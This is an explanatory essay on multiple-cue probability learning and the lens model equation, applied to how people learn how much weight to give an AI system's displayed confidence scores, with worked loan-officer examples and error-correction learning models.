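# Multiple-cue probability learning as a model for learning what AI confidence is worth

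## How cue-learning experiments work, and how an AI confidence score fits them

Multiple-cue probability learning is an experimental method psychologists have used since the 1950s to study how people learn to predict something from several pieces of imperfect information. A participant looks at the information, makes a prediction, learns the true answer and moves on to the next case, often for a hundred cases or more. Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Dual-processes in learning and judgment*, define it as learning to predict a criterion from a set of novel cues, with feedback after each judgment. The criterion is what the person is trying to predict, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a borrower will repay. A cue is any piece of information that helps predict the criterion, but not with certainty.

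Many AI systems now display a number beside their answers, such as "87% confident". That number is a cue in the same sense, because it gives some information about whether the answer is right. A user who later finds out whether each answer was right can learn how much weight to give the number. Experiments with AI scores are recent, but cue-learning research goes back seventy years, so it would be useful to know how far the older results apply to AI scores.

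### A standard experiment

Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, ran eight fairly typical experiments. In most of them, the participant assesses job applicants. A screen shows one applicant's results on four personality tests, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The participant clicks on one of five levels of suitability, from very poor to very good, and the applicant's actual suitability then appears underneath as outcome feedback. After 80 such trials, the participant completes 40 more without feedback, which measure what they have learned so far.

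A computer generated the artificial applicants, drawing each test result at random and independently of the others. Only two of the four tests were related to suitability. In the simplest version, suitability was the sum of those two results plus random noise, and Rolison set the noise so that even predictions from the best linear combination of the tests would correlate only 0.87 with the outcome. A participant who had worked out the rule perfectly would therefore still make some wrong predictions.

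Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion in the environment. In the applicant task each of the two relevant tests has a correlation of about 0.6 with suitability (the arithmetic follows from two equal, independent tests and the noise), and each irrelevant test has a correlation of about zero. Cue weight is the counterpart on the person's side: how strongly the judgments depend on the cue. The usual way to estimate it is to fit a regression to one person's judgments,

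judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + error,

where x₁ to x₄ are the four test results and b₁ to b₄ are the cue weights. A single trial is no use for this. Someone who answers "good" for an applicant with high results on tests 1 and 2 may have relied on either test or on both, and only a run of trials in which the two vary independently can separate them. The correlation between the judgments and the criterion gives the person's achievement, which the lens model equation later breaks down into parts.

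Rolison asked people which cues they had used after the test trials, and treated their answers as a separate measure because earlier studies had found that people performed well above chance on difficult tasks but gave poor accounts of which cues mattered. That finding is open to challenge, and *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) re-examined it with new measures of self-insight and with "rolling regression", which refits the equation over a moving window of trials to track how a person's weights change.

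Older experiments did the same thing with cards. In one from 1965, described in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999), Todd and Hammond gave 72 Colorado undergraduates cards showing a circle. The cues were the circle's size, the position of a chord across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. The criterion was a number on the back of the card.

Both of these tasks are graded, meaning that the criterion lies on a scale and a prediction can be nearly right, whereas in a yes/no task it can only be right or wrong. The best-known yes/no task is the weather prediction task, in which people see one, two or three of four cards bearing geometric shapes and say "rain" or "sunshine". When the card most closely tied to rain appears, the outcome is rain 75% of the time. Outcome feedback is less informative in yes/no tasks than in graded ones, because a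 wrong answer doesn't show how far off it was.

Cues can also be graded or discrete. Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in the encyclopedia entry *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, call tasks with continuous cues "metric" and tasks with discrete cues "nonmetric". According to *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, at least some kinds of feedback beyond the bare outcome improved performance in most metric studies, while in nonmetric studies the extra feedback tended to have no effect or make performance worse. *Exemplar effects in categorization and multiple-cue judgment* (2003) notes that research on categorization emphasises memory for past examples, whereas research on multiple-cue judgment usually assumes that people learn a rule for each cue and combine the rules. An AI confidence score doesn't fit neatly into these divisions, because it is a graded cue but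 what it most directly predicts, whether the answer is right, is usually yes or no.

### Origins

The method comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He held that people know the world only through uncertain signs, and that psychology should study the structure of that uncertainty as carefully as it studies the person. In 1951, Brunswik and Herma made an object's weight depend imperfectly on which hand received it, in ratios of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Participants developed an illusion of weight tied to the side, and this perceptual learning conflicted with what they were learning consciously.

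Holzworth credits Smedslund with the first study after Brunswik to use single and multiple cues, done in Oslo in 1955. Smedslund concluded that people can learn this way, though slowly and inefficiently, and that they differ greatly in how much they learn. Two larger programmes followed. In the United States, Hammond and his students introduced regression analysis and compared the judgments of clinical psychologists with those of people learning neutral cues. In Sweden, Björkman had participants predict how long a ball would take to roll down a chute, and Brehmer began a long series of experiments in the early 1970s. By October 1999, Holzworth's bibliography listed 315 references, including dissertations and technical reports.

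### What a confidence score is, and two ways for it to be good

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to a particular answer. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain that many classifiers, including logistic regression and most neural networks, produce this score as a by-product because they compute a probability for every possible label before choosing one. Other methods run several versions of a model and measure how much their outputs vary. For large language models, researchers derive scores from the probabilities of the words in the answer or from repeated sampling, but Li and Steyvers describe this as an open problem.

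Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. A score can have either one without the other, as four invented systems show. Each system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| System | First 50 answers | Other 50 answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shows 70%, 70% right | shows 70%, 70% right | yes | 0.50 |
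| B | shows 90%, 90% right | shows 50%, 50% right | yes | 0.74 |
| C | shows 99%, 90% right | shows 80%, 50% right | no | 0.74 |
| D | shows 90%, 70% right | shows 50%, 70% right | no | 0.50 |

Li and Steyvers measure discrimination by AUC, the area under the curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (counting ties as half), so 0.50 means the score is useless for telling them apart.

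In cue-learning terms, discrimination corresponds to cue validity. The scores of systems B and C have the same correlation with being right, about 0.44. C's only problem is that its scores overstate its accuracy, and a user who learns to read 99% as 90% and 80% as 50% gets as much information from C as from B. System D's average confidence matches its accuracy, at 70%, but the best a user can learn is to ignore its score. Li and Steyvers point out that developers, too, can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

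Suppose a user would get 70% of the questions in each half of the set right alone, and knows it. With system B, the user should follow the AI when it shows 90% and keep their own answer when it shows 50%. They would then get 45 answers right in the first half and 35 in the second, for a total of 80, although the user and the AI would each get no more than 70 alone. Systems A and D offer no such gain. With system C, a user who takes the scores literally always defers to the AI, because 80% and 99% both exceed 70%, and gets 70 right. Learning how often the AI is right at each score would raise that total to 80.

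### One cue or several

There are two ways to treat the score as a cue, and they differ in the criterion.

If the confidence score is treated as the only cue, the criterion is whether the AI is right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) used a nearly pure version of this task. Its 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, saw which colour an AI picked as the most numerous and its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged the AI "correct" or "wrong". They received feedback immediately after each of 50 trials. Looking harder at the dots couldn't help, because the colours had equal numbers, and always trusting the AI would have been right only half the time. Someone who used the score perfectly could have judged the AI correctly on 97% of trials.

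In the multiple-cue interpretation, the criterion is the outcome itself, and the AI's confidence score is one cue alongside whatever else the user knows. The *Beyond Accuracy* experiment of Li and Steyvers has this form. On each of 100 trials, 110 participants watched dots in four colours for three seconds, chose the colour they thought was most common, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's choice and its confidence, revised their answer if they wished, and learned the correct colour. Participants' own impressions were informative, since they were right 55% of the time unaided, compared with 25% for guessing. So each participant had to combine a visual impression, the AI's answer and the AI's score.

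On this second reading, confidence alone does not indicate which outcome to expect. A lending system might predict "will repay" at 90% for one applicant and "will default" at 90% for another. Across many applicants, the raw score might therefore have no correlation with repayment, and a regression of a loan officer's judgments on it could give a weight near zero even if the officer used the score perfectly. When there are two outcomes, the solution is to combine the score and the recommendation into a single probability of repayment, 90% for the first applicant and 10% for the second, which behaves like an ordinary cue.

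Which laboratory results apply depends on whether the user's task is read as having one cue or several. If it has one cue, the relevant findings are about how many trials people need to learn a single relation, and whether its direction and shape matter. These findings still apply if the task has several cues, because the user needs some idea of how often the AI is right at a given score before comparing that with their own certainty. But additional cues make the task harder. The user may give the score less weight because another cue is present. The AI and the user may be looking at the same evidence, so that the score partly repeats what the user already knows. And when the final answer is wrong, the user cannot tell from the outcome whether the error came from their own impression, the AI, or the way they combined the two.

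Success in a one-cue experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary AI use than it may appear, and Li and Steyvers list the lack of independent predictions among the limitations of *Learning to Trust*. The one-cue task is still a fair model of some situations, such as reading a machine translation from an unfamiliar language, where the reader has little besides the score to go on. It fits a radiologist less well, because the radiologist can also examine the scan the AI is judging.

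### Where the score differs from a laboratory cue

Experimenters choose cues such as the position of a chord in a circle because they mean nothing to participants before the first trial. Rolison's personality tests were likewise identified only by letters. But "confidence" is a familiar word, and people already have a belief about what it should predict. In the model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their participants' judgments, people expect from the start that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. A meaningful label can speed up or hinder learning, depending on whether the belief is true.

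A score also states how likely an answer is to be right. A long line or a large circle implies no particular probability, so the learner has to work out the relation from scratch. "80%" literally means that four in five such answers are right. The user could apply that rule on the first trial and then correct it with experience. Starting from the literal meaning helps if the system is calibrated and hinders if it is overconfident. It can also lead users to confuse the value of a score with its validity as a cue. System D, for example, shows 90% on half its answers, but that number has zero validity.

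Finally, the score comes with a recommendation. Participants in the applicant task have to make their own judgment, whereas an AI's user can accept its answer without weighing anything. This makes cue weights harder to estimate, because a person who agrees with the AI may have relied on the score, the recommendation or their own reading of the case. *Beyond Accuracy* partly solves this by recording an answer before the advice appears, which makes any revision visible. Much software shows the recommendation and the score immediately, so the user's own view of the case may already depend on the advice they are supposed to check.

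## The lens model equation applied to a person using an AI score

When a person makes poor predictions with an AI score on the screen, they may be giving the score too little weight or using it differently from one case to the next, or the score may be a weak cue. Achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the criterion, is low in all three situations. The lens model equation splits achievement into parts that can be used to distinguish them.

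### Two regressions on the same cues

Brunswik's lens model is a diagram with the criterion on the left, the person's judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, like rays of light passing through a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, trace the idea to Fritz Heider, Brunswik's colleague in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Heider wasn't concerned with measurement, which was central to Brunswik's work. Kaufmann and colleagues also call the model a framework rather than a theory. It doesn't predict how people will judge, but it requires researchers to describe the environment and the person in the same terms so that they can compare the two.

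In 1955 Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. We can't tell from that number alone whether inkblot responses carry little information about IQ or whether the psychologists misread them.

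To separate these possibilities, a researcher fits two regressions to the same cases, using the same cues:

criterion = e₀ + e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + residual

judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + residual

The first equation describes the environment, and the second is the regression that gives a person's cue weights. If the e's and b's are in the same proportions, the person is weighting the cues correctly.

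### The equation

Put the criterion and the judgment in standard units, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Write each as a prediction plus a residual: the criterion is Pe + Ue and the judgment is Ps + Us. The covariance then has four parts:

cov(Pe, Ps) + cov(Pe, Us) + cov(Ue, Ps) + cov(Ue, Us)

The two middle parts are zero. Least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue it includes. Both regressions include the same cues, so the residuals of each are also uncorrelated with the predictions of the other.

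A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. In standard units, the standard deviation of a regression's predictions is its multiple correlation R, and that of its residuals is √(1−R²). Substituting these into the two remaining parts gives the lens model equation:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best linear combination of the cues follows the criterion.
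- Rs is consistency: how closely a linear combination of the cues follows the person's judgments.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It depends only on the proportions of the weights, so doubling all of a person's weights leaves it unchanged.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Kaufmann (2009) reports in *Flesh on the bones* that Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an early version of the equation in 1964, and that Tucker simplified it that year by introducing G. Other names for the equation's terms are common in the literature. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, for example, uses "policy matching" for G and "cognitive control" for Rs.

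Only two of the three terms in the first product, G and Rs, describe the person. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) therefore also reports G·Rs, which measures the person's contribution separately from the predictability of the task. Without that separation, a user would appear to have become a better judge when their company installed a better AI.

### A loan officer with an AI score

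Suppose a loan officer predicts how much of each loan the borrower will repay. An AI system displays a repayment score that combines its recommendation with its confidence, and the officer also has an impression from an interview. The score has a validity of 0.70 and the impression 0.30. The two are uncorrelated, and for now C is zero.

When cues are uncorrelated, their squared validities sum to Re², so Re = √(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.76. That is the most anyone can achieve by combining these two cues linearly, and it requires weighting them 7 to 3.

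Suppose the officer weights the AI score and their own information equally. If the officer is perfectly consistent, achievement is (0.70 + 0.30)/√2 = 0.71, which makes G equal to 0.71/0.76, or 0.93. The officer does barely better than the score alone, which achieves 0.70, despite having information that the AI lacks. If consistency drops to 0.85, achievement drops to 0.60, and the bank would get better predictions by using the score alone.

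The same arithmetic gives the results for other weights.

| Weight on AI score : weight on impression | G | Achievement if Rs = 1 | Achievement if Rs = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 : 3 (best) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1 : 0 (score only) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 : 7 (reversed) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0 : 1 (impression only) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Moderately wrong weights reduce achievement only slightly. Compared with the best weights, equal weighting lowers it by 0.05 and ignoring the impression altogether lowers it by 0.06. This is because, with uncorrelated cues in standard units, G is the cosine of the angle between the officer's weights and the best weights, and a cosine stays close to 1 until the angle is fairly large. The angle for equal weights is about 22 degrees. Achievement falls a lot only when the officer relies heavily on the weaker cue.

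Inconsistency has no such tolerance, because achievement falls in direct proportion to Rs. At a consistency of 0.85, about 28% of the variation in the officer's judgments has no linear relation to either cue. Even with perfect weights, the officer needs a consistency above 0.92 to beat the score. With equal weights, the officer needs one above 0.99, which is hardly realistic for a person.

The two faults also call for different remedies. An officer at 0.60 would reach 0.65 by learning the right weights while remaining as erratic as before, and 0.71 by keeping the equal weights and applying them without error. In this example, teaching the officer exactly how good the score is would help less than getting them to use it the same way every time. This wouldn't be true of an officer who ignores the score, because their main problem is the weights. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring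 the Source and Nature of Noise* argues that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than cognitive bias does.

One way to remove inconsistency is to replace the officer with a regression fitted to the officer's own judgments. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and Karelaia and Hogarth use G·Re to estimate the regression's achievement. For the erratic officer with equal weights, the estimate is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the officer's own judgments. The regression uses the same wrong weights but applies them consistently.

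With equal weighting, the officer falls further behind the score alone as the AI improves. If the score's validity rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the officer keeps using equal weights with a consistency of 0.85, achievement rises from 0.60 to 0.69, but the gap between the officer and the score alone widens from 0.10 to 0.16. A manager who looked only at the officer's accuracy would see the improvement but miss the wider gap.

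The assumption that the two cues are uncorrelated also matters. If the AI had access to the interview notes, and the score and the impression correlated 0.50, the impression would add almost nothing to the score. Re would be 0.70, the same as the score's validity, and an officer who consistently gave the two equal weight would have an achievement of only 0.58.

### Information the AI lacks

So far the officer's departures from the linear model have been pure noise. But the officer might mark an applicant down after hearing that the applicant's employer is about to close. Neither cue contains that fact, so the reduction ends up in the residual of the judgment regression. If the borrower then defaults, the residual of the environment regression is negative too. When this happens often, C, the correlation between the two sets of residuals, is positive.

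C can add a good deal to achievement. With Re at 0.76 and Rs at 0.85, the product of the two square roots is 0.34, so each 0.10 of C adds about 0.034. A C of 0.29 would bring the officer with equal weights from 0.60 back to 0.70, level with the score. A C of 0.50 would bring the officer to 0.77, slightly above the maximum achievable by linear weighting of the two recorded cues.

The meaning of a low Rs therefore depends on C. An officer with Rs of 0.85 and C near zero is probably erratic and would do better to stick to a rule. If C is 0.50, the same Rs reflects useful knowledge, which would be lost if a model replaced the officer. Calling Rs "consistency" is a little misleading, since it falls whenever the judge uses information the researcher didn't record. The researcher can check directly by presenting some cases twice, because an officer using unrecorded information will tend to repeat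 the earlier answer, while an erratic one will give a different answer.

The AI also lacks the interview impression, but the impression doesn't contribute to C, because the researcher recorded it as a cue. C reflects only what is missing from the regressions. If a study records the user's own answer before the AI's advice appears, as Li and Steyvers did in their experiment with coloured dots, much of the user's private knowledge becomes an ordinary cue.

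Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can also differ from zero because people use the recorded cues nonlinearly, so Kaufmann's label for it, "unmodelled knowledge", doesn't necessarily mean extra facts. This is a particular risk with AI scores, because what a confidence score implies about repayment depends on the recommendation beside it. If a researcher enters the two as separate linear cues instead of combining them, neither regression can represent that relation. An officer who understands it perfectly will then have residuals that correlate with the environment's, and will appear to know something about borrowers that isn't in the recorded cues.

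### A good description of a judge need not be the judge's method

Suppose an officer applies a cut-off to the AI score instead of weighing it, predicting "high repayment" when the score is above average and "low repayment" otherwise. If the scores are normally distributed, their correlation with these judgments is 0.80. A linear model therefore predicts the judgments fairly well, even though the officer uses a cut-off. The officer also appears inconsistent, with an Rs of 0.80, despite following the rule in every case. By coincidence, Karelaia and Hogarth also report a mean consistency of 0.80 across studies.

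In 1960 Hoffman called linear models of judges "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a judge's decisions but not necessarily the thinking behind them. Kaufmann and colleagues warn in a note on the lens model that if the underlying process isn't additive, it may be difficult or impossible to assess how important any one cue is. So an estimated weight of 0.5 on an AI score describes a pattern of judgments. It doesn't show that the user consciously gave the score half the influence, and it may not predict what the user will do if the AI starts showing scores in a different range.

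An AI recommendation may also change how much weight a person gives the other cues. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models this effect, which can move the person toward the recommendation or away from it. An officer who sees "will default, 95%" might start to give more weight to missed payments. A regression with one fixed weight per cue would average over such shifts.

The equation also doesn't measure errors of scale, because it consists of correlations. Suppose two users of the overconfident system C, from the table of four invented systems, report how likely each answer is to be right. One takes the scores literally and the other has learned the true rates. Their reports correlate perfectly with each other and equally well with the outcomes, so their achievement in the equation is the same, even though the first user will defer to the AI too often. Stewart later extended the lens model with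 Murphy's skill score, a measure from weather forecasting that Kaufmann describes as giving a more precise assessment of forecasting accuracy. It penalises errors in the level and spread of the judgments, so the extension seems worth the extra work for confidence scores.

### Studies of people using automated aids

Engineers applied the lens model to people working with automation well before today's AI systems. The closest match to the loan officer is a doctoral thesis by Baumgart, *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction*, which expanded the model to include an automated aid. Participants judged the probability that two aircraft would come into conflict, or the quality of care that patients with high blood pressure received. Some participants' displays only helped them perceive the cues, while others' helped them understand what the cues meant. The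 second group achieved more in both tasks, and in the decomposition the difference came mainly from consistency rather than knowledge of the task. This fits the worked example, although the displays weren't confidence scores.

Baumgart also found that participants who received a finished automated assessment in the blood-pressure task agreed with one another less than those who received either kind of help with the cues. This may seem surprising, since a shared recommendation gives everyone the same anchor. Participants may have differed in how much they relied on it, but the lower agreement alone doesn't establish this.

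Bass and Pritchett's *Human-Automated Judge Learning* treats the person and the automation as two judges and measures how far they conflict and how far the person compromises. Their participants learned from the automation over time, and those who judged better on their own also better predicted the automation's conclusions. Information about the automation's strategy affected both conflict and compromise. Related work used the equation for training. *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance* tested decision aids of varying quality and used lens-model measures as feedback to help people calibrate their trust in them. *Trust automation and feedback* describes how such information can help a person understand another agent's judgment policy and performance. In the example, the bank would give the officer the 0.70 at the start, so the officer wouldn't have to infer it from hundreds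 of loans.

### Recent studies that estimate weights on AI advice

Newer studies more often estimate how much weight people give to AI advice without using the full equation. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), people judged items in sequence and had access to a tally of earlier judgments and an AI indicator. The analysis predicts each judgment from the tally, the AI's verdict and the truth. The tally and the verdict are both expressed as log odds, and a strict Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. The estimated weight on the AI's verdict was 0.47 in one condition and 0.42 in the other.

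The AI's weight of 0.47 could reflect too little reliance on the AI, too much noise in people's judgments, or both, because erratic judgments shrink all the weights in a logistic regression together. It therefore doesn't show that people gave the AI less than half the weight it deserved. G and Rs can be confused in the same way. The ratio between two weights avoids this problem. By that measure, one AI prediction counted for as much as about 5.9 earlier human judgments in one condition and 3.5 in the other. Much like C, the truth term picks up anything people knew beyond the tally and the AI. It was small, which suggests that they had little private knowledge.

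*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) estimates a separate AI weight for each participant (DGP means "data-generating process"). Participants viewed 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. Those who believed the AI was 20 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own first estimate gave it about 0.06 less. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that changing someone's belief would change the weight. Judging whether a weight is too high or too low also requires comparing it with the AI's actual validity.

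People may not give an AI score a fixed weight. In the pathology study *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated a percentage from tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI prediction. The study regresses the final estimate on the first estimate and the prediction, with separate models for congruent and incongruent AI advice. This split can show whether people weigh the same AI differently when it agrees with them. Each regression allows participants different baselines but estimates the same weights for all of them, so a mix of people who always follow the AI and people who never do could look like a group of moderate users.

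*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applies the lens model to the AI itself. It compares the cue weights of language models with those implied by an organisation's past decisions, using the cosine between the two sets of weights. When cues are correlated, this isn't exactly G, but it measures much the same thing. On German consumer credit cases, GPT-5.4-nano's decisions were highly predictable from the cues, with an AUC of 0.94, but the cosine was −0.25 and its decisions matched the recorded ratings in only 44% of a balanced set of cases. The model applied a very consistent policy that had little to do with the bank's, so its output would be a cue of low validity for the loan officer.

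Other researchers have used the lens model without estimating weights. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents a trustworthiness assessment model with a system's actual trustworthiness on the left of the lens and the user's perception of it on the right. Between them are many cues, including displayed uncertainty, company logos and what colleagues say about the system. The model adds two steps that are assumed in the lens model equation. A cue has to be available, and the user has to notice it. If users never open the menu that contains a score, the score has a weight of zero for reasons unrelated to learning.

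Their criterion, actual trustworthiness, is harder to work with because it can't be observed directly and depends on the user's own standards. For example, 85% accuracy might satisfy a novice, while an expert would want 95%. Without measured values of the criterion, nobody can calculate Re, G or C. A narrower criterion, such as whether each answer is right, would solve this but would leave out fairness, privacy and whatever else the user cares about.

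None of these recent studies divides a person's reliance on a graded confidence score into G, Re, Rs and C, and such studies appear to be scarce. The obstacle is the data required, not the mathematics. A suitable experiment would use a question with two possible answers and record the user's probability before the AI's advice appears, the AI's probability for the same answer, the user's final probability and the true outcome. It would need enough trials to fit a separate regression for each person, and it would repeat some cases to help distinguish users who had information the AI lacked from those who were merely erratic.

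## Models of learning from error, and how many trials the task needs

The lens model equation describes a person's cue weights over a run of cases, but not how the person arrived at them. Learning models explain this by specifying how each outcome changes the weights. The number of outcomes separately limits how much anyone can learn from them, so a user who has seen an AI make 30 predictions may be unsure about its score simply because 30 are too few.

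### The error-correction rule

In 1972 the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that a signal, such as a light, predicts a shock. The main idea is that an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome is surprising. For several cues, the rule is

change in wᵢ = α × (outcome − prediction) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of cue i and wᵢ is its weight. The prediction is the sum of all the cue values multiplied by their weights. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If the outcome exceeds the prediction by 1 and α is 0.1, a cue with a value of 2 gains 0.2 in weight, a cue with a value of 1 gains 0.1, and a cue with a value of 0 gains nothing.

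The original rule covered only cues that were present or absent. Gluck and Bower (1988) point out in *From Conditioning to Category Learning* that it is essentially the same as a rule Widrow and Hoff proposed for adaptive networks in 1960, now usually called the delta rule. Over many trials, the delta rule's weights approach those of a least-squares regression of the outcome on the cues. A learner who follows the rule in small steps therefore ends up with a lens-model matching score, G, close to 1, without having to compute a regression or remember earlier cases.

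All the cues share a single prediction error, so what a person learns about one cue depends on the others. Kamin first taught animals that a light predicted a shock. He then presented the light together with a tone before each shock, and the animals learned almost nothing about the tone. Under the rule, this happens because the light already predicted the shock and left no error to learn from. By the same logic, a radiologist who already predicts most diagnoses correctly from the scan would learn little about an AI score that matches their predictions.

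Gluck and Bower tested the rule on university students. The students read the charts of 250 invented patients, which showed which of four symptoms each patient had, and chose between two fictitious diseases, with feedback after each choice. When one disease was much rarer than the other, students substantially overestimated how strongly the most valid symptom pointed to the rare disease, as the rule predicted. AI errors are often rare too, so users might overestimate how often a warning sign means that the answer is wrong, although this is only an inference from a study of invented symptoms.

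Another known failure of the rule, which Gluck and Bower note, is that it can't explain "learned irrelevance", in which an animal is very slow to learn that a signal has become informative after experiencing it as unrelated to the outcome. This could matter if a developer replaces a useless confidence score with a good one, because the rule predicts that users will learn about the new score as quickly as if they had never seen the old one.

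### The rule applied to an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers adapt the rule to a displayed confidence score. Their model has two parts, one that converts the score into a belief about accuracy and one that revises the conversion after feedback. The conversion is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of displayed confidence

The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. The intercept b is baseline trust, and the slope w is confidence sensitivity. Someone who takes every score literally has b = 0 and w = 1, while someone who ignores the score has w = 0. Someone with a negative w expects accuracy to fall as confidence rises.

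Psychologists had used the same function to describe how people distort stated probabilities, and *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) applied it to algorithmic recommendations. In the paper's example, a loan manager has no bias at 50% but a sensitivity of 0.5, so an 80% chance of repayment feels like 67%. The algorithm would have to display 94% to make the manager believe 80%. The manager's sensitivity is fixed, whereas both parameters in Li and Steyvers's model change with experience.

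After each case, the user compares the outcome, 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they expected. Both parameters then move:

change in b = α × (outcome − perceived accuracy)

change in w = α × (outcome − perceived accuracy) × log odds of displayed confidence

This is the error-correction rule with two cues, the log odds of the score and a constant equal to 1. The weight on the constant is baseline trust.

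Suppose a user starts with a trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, the average starting values that Li and Steyvers estimated for their participants. With these values, the user expects the AI to be right about 65% of the time when its score is 50%. Let the learning rate be 0.18, an illustrative value from the centre of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. The fitted rates varied widely. The example uses a single learning rate, whereas Li and Steyvers allowed each person four, with separate rates for trust and sensitivity after right and wrong answers.

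The AI displays 90% and turns out to be wrong.

1. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the log odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12. The user expected the AI to be right 89% of the time.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. Trust changes by 0.18 × −0.89 = −0.16, falling from 0.60 to 0.44.
4. Sensitivity changes by −0.16 × 2.20 = −0.35, falling from 0.69 to 0.34.
5. The next time the AI displays 90%, the log odds of perceived accuracy are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, so the user expects it to be right about 76% of the time.

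If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been 0.11 and belief in a 90% score would have risen from 89% to 90%. After the mistake, it takes five right answers in a row at 90% to bring the belief back to about 89%. The model produces this apparent overreaction without giving errors extra weight, because a wrong answer at 90% creates a much larger prediction error than a right one.

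The mistake also changes what the user believes about scores that the AI didn't display.

| Displayed score | Perceived accuracy before the mistake | Perceived accuracy after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% |
| 30% | 50% | 54% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% |
| 70% | 77% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 76% |

Belief in the low scores rises because the drop in sensitivity flattens the whole line. The user now sees less difference between high and low confidence, and for low scores this raises belief by more than the small drop in trust lowers it.

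A score of 50% has log odds of zero, so sensitivity doesn't change at that score, whatever the outcome. A user could see a thousand answers at 50% and learn a great deal about baseline trust but nothing about whether confidence matters. The change in sensitivity is 0.41 times the change in baseline trust at 60%, and 4.6 times at 99%. Sensitivity therefore changes mostly in response to outcomes at extreme scores, where a few surprises can have a large effect.

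A system that displays only scores between 85% and 95% has the opposite problem. Every score has log odds between 1.7 and 2.9, so trust and sensitivity always move in the same direction. If the AI is right less often than it claims, the user can learn to discount its scores by lowering either parameter. The two methods give similar beliefs for scores around 90% but very different beliefs for a score of 50%, which the system never displays.

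Researchers still dispute how far people learn by error correction. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* proposes that habit and short-term memory together could produce learning that researchers have attributed to reward prediction errors. By contrast, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which deals with repeated use of AI advice, cites work arguing that changes in trust depend on users' expectations as well as outcomes, as an error-correction rule would imply. The log-odds model could describe people's judgments well even if they don't make its calculations, as with Hoffman's paramorphic models of judges.

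### Attention, stored cases and slower learning

When cues are uncorrelated, the regression weight of one cue doesn't depend on how valid the others are, so the basic rule predicts no competition between them after enough trials. But a well-established result, described in a later section, is that people continue to give a cue less weight when another cue is more valid. In *An Attentionally-Based Connectionist Model of Overshadowing and Cue-Competition in Human Learning*, Kruschke and Johansen proposed a model that also adjusts attention. *A model of probabilistic category learning* (1999) presents their full version, RASHNL ("Rapid Attention SHifts aNd Learning").

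*Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes how the model handles a single trial. The model compares the current case with cases stored in memory, and the most similar ones contribute most to the prediction. Attention determines how much each cue counts towards similarity. After feedback, the model first shifts attention away from cues that caused the error and towards cues that would have reduced it. It then adjusts the associations between stored cases and outcomes. In a separate step, it adjusts how attention is allocated at the start of the next trial, so a large shift on one trial may carry over only slightly to the next.

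The first principle is that attention is limited and shifts quickly after errors. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%. After such an error, a user might shift attention from the score to another feature of the case, such as image blur, and then find that blur doesn't predict errors. If the user doesn't retain the shift, they will go back to using the score on later cases. This switching would show up as low consistency (Rs) in the lens model equation, even though the user's average weights might be about right.

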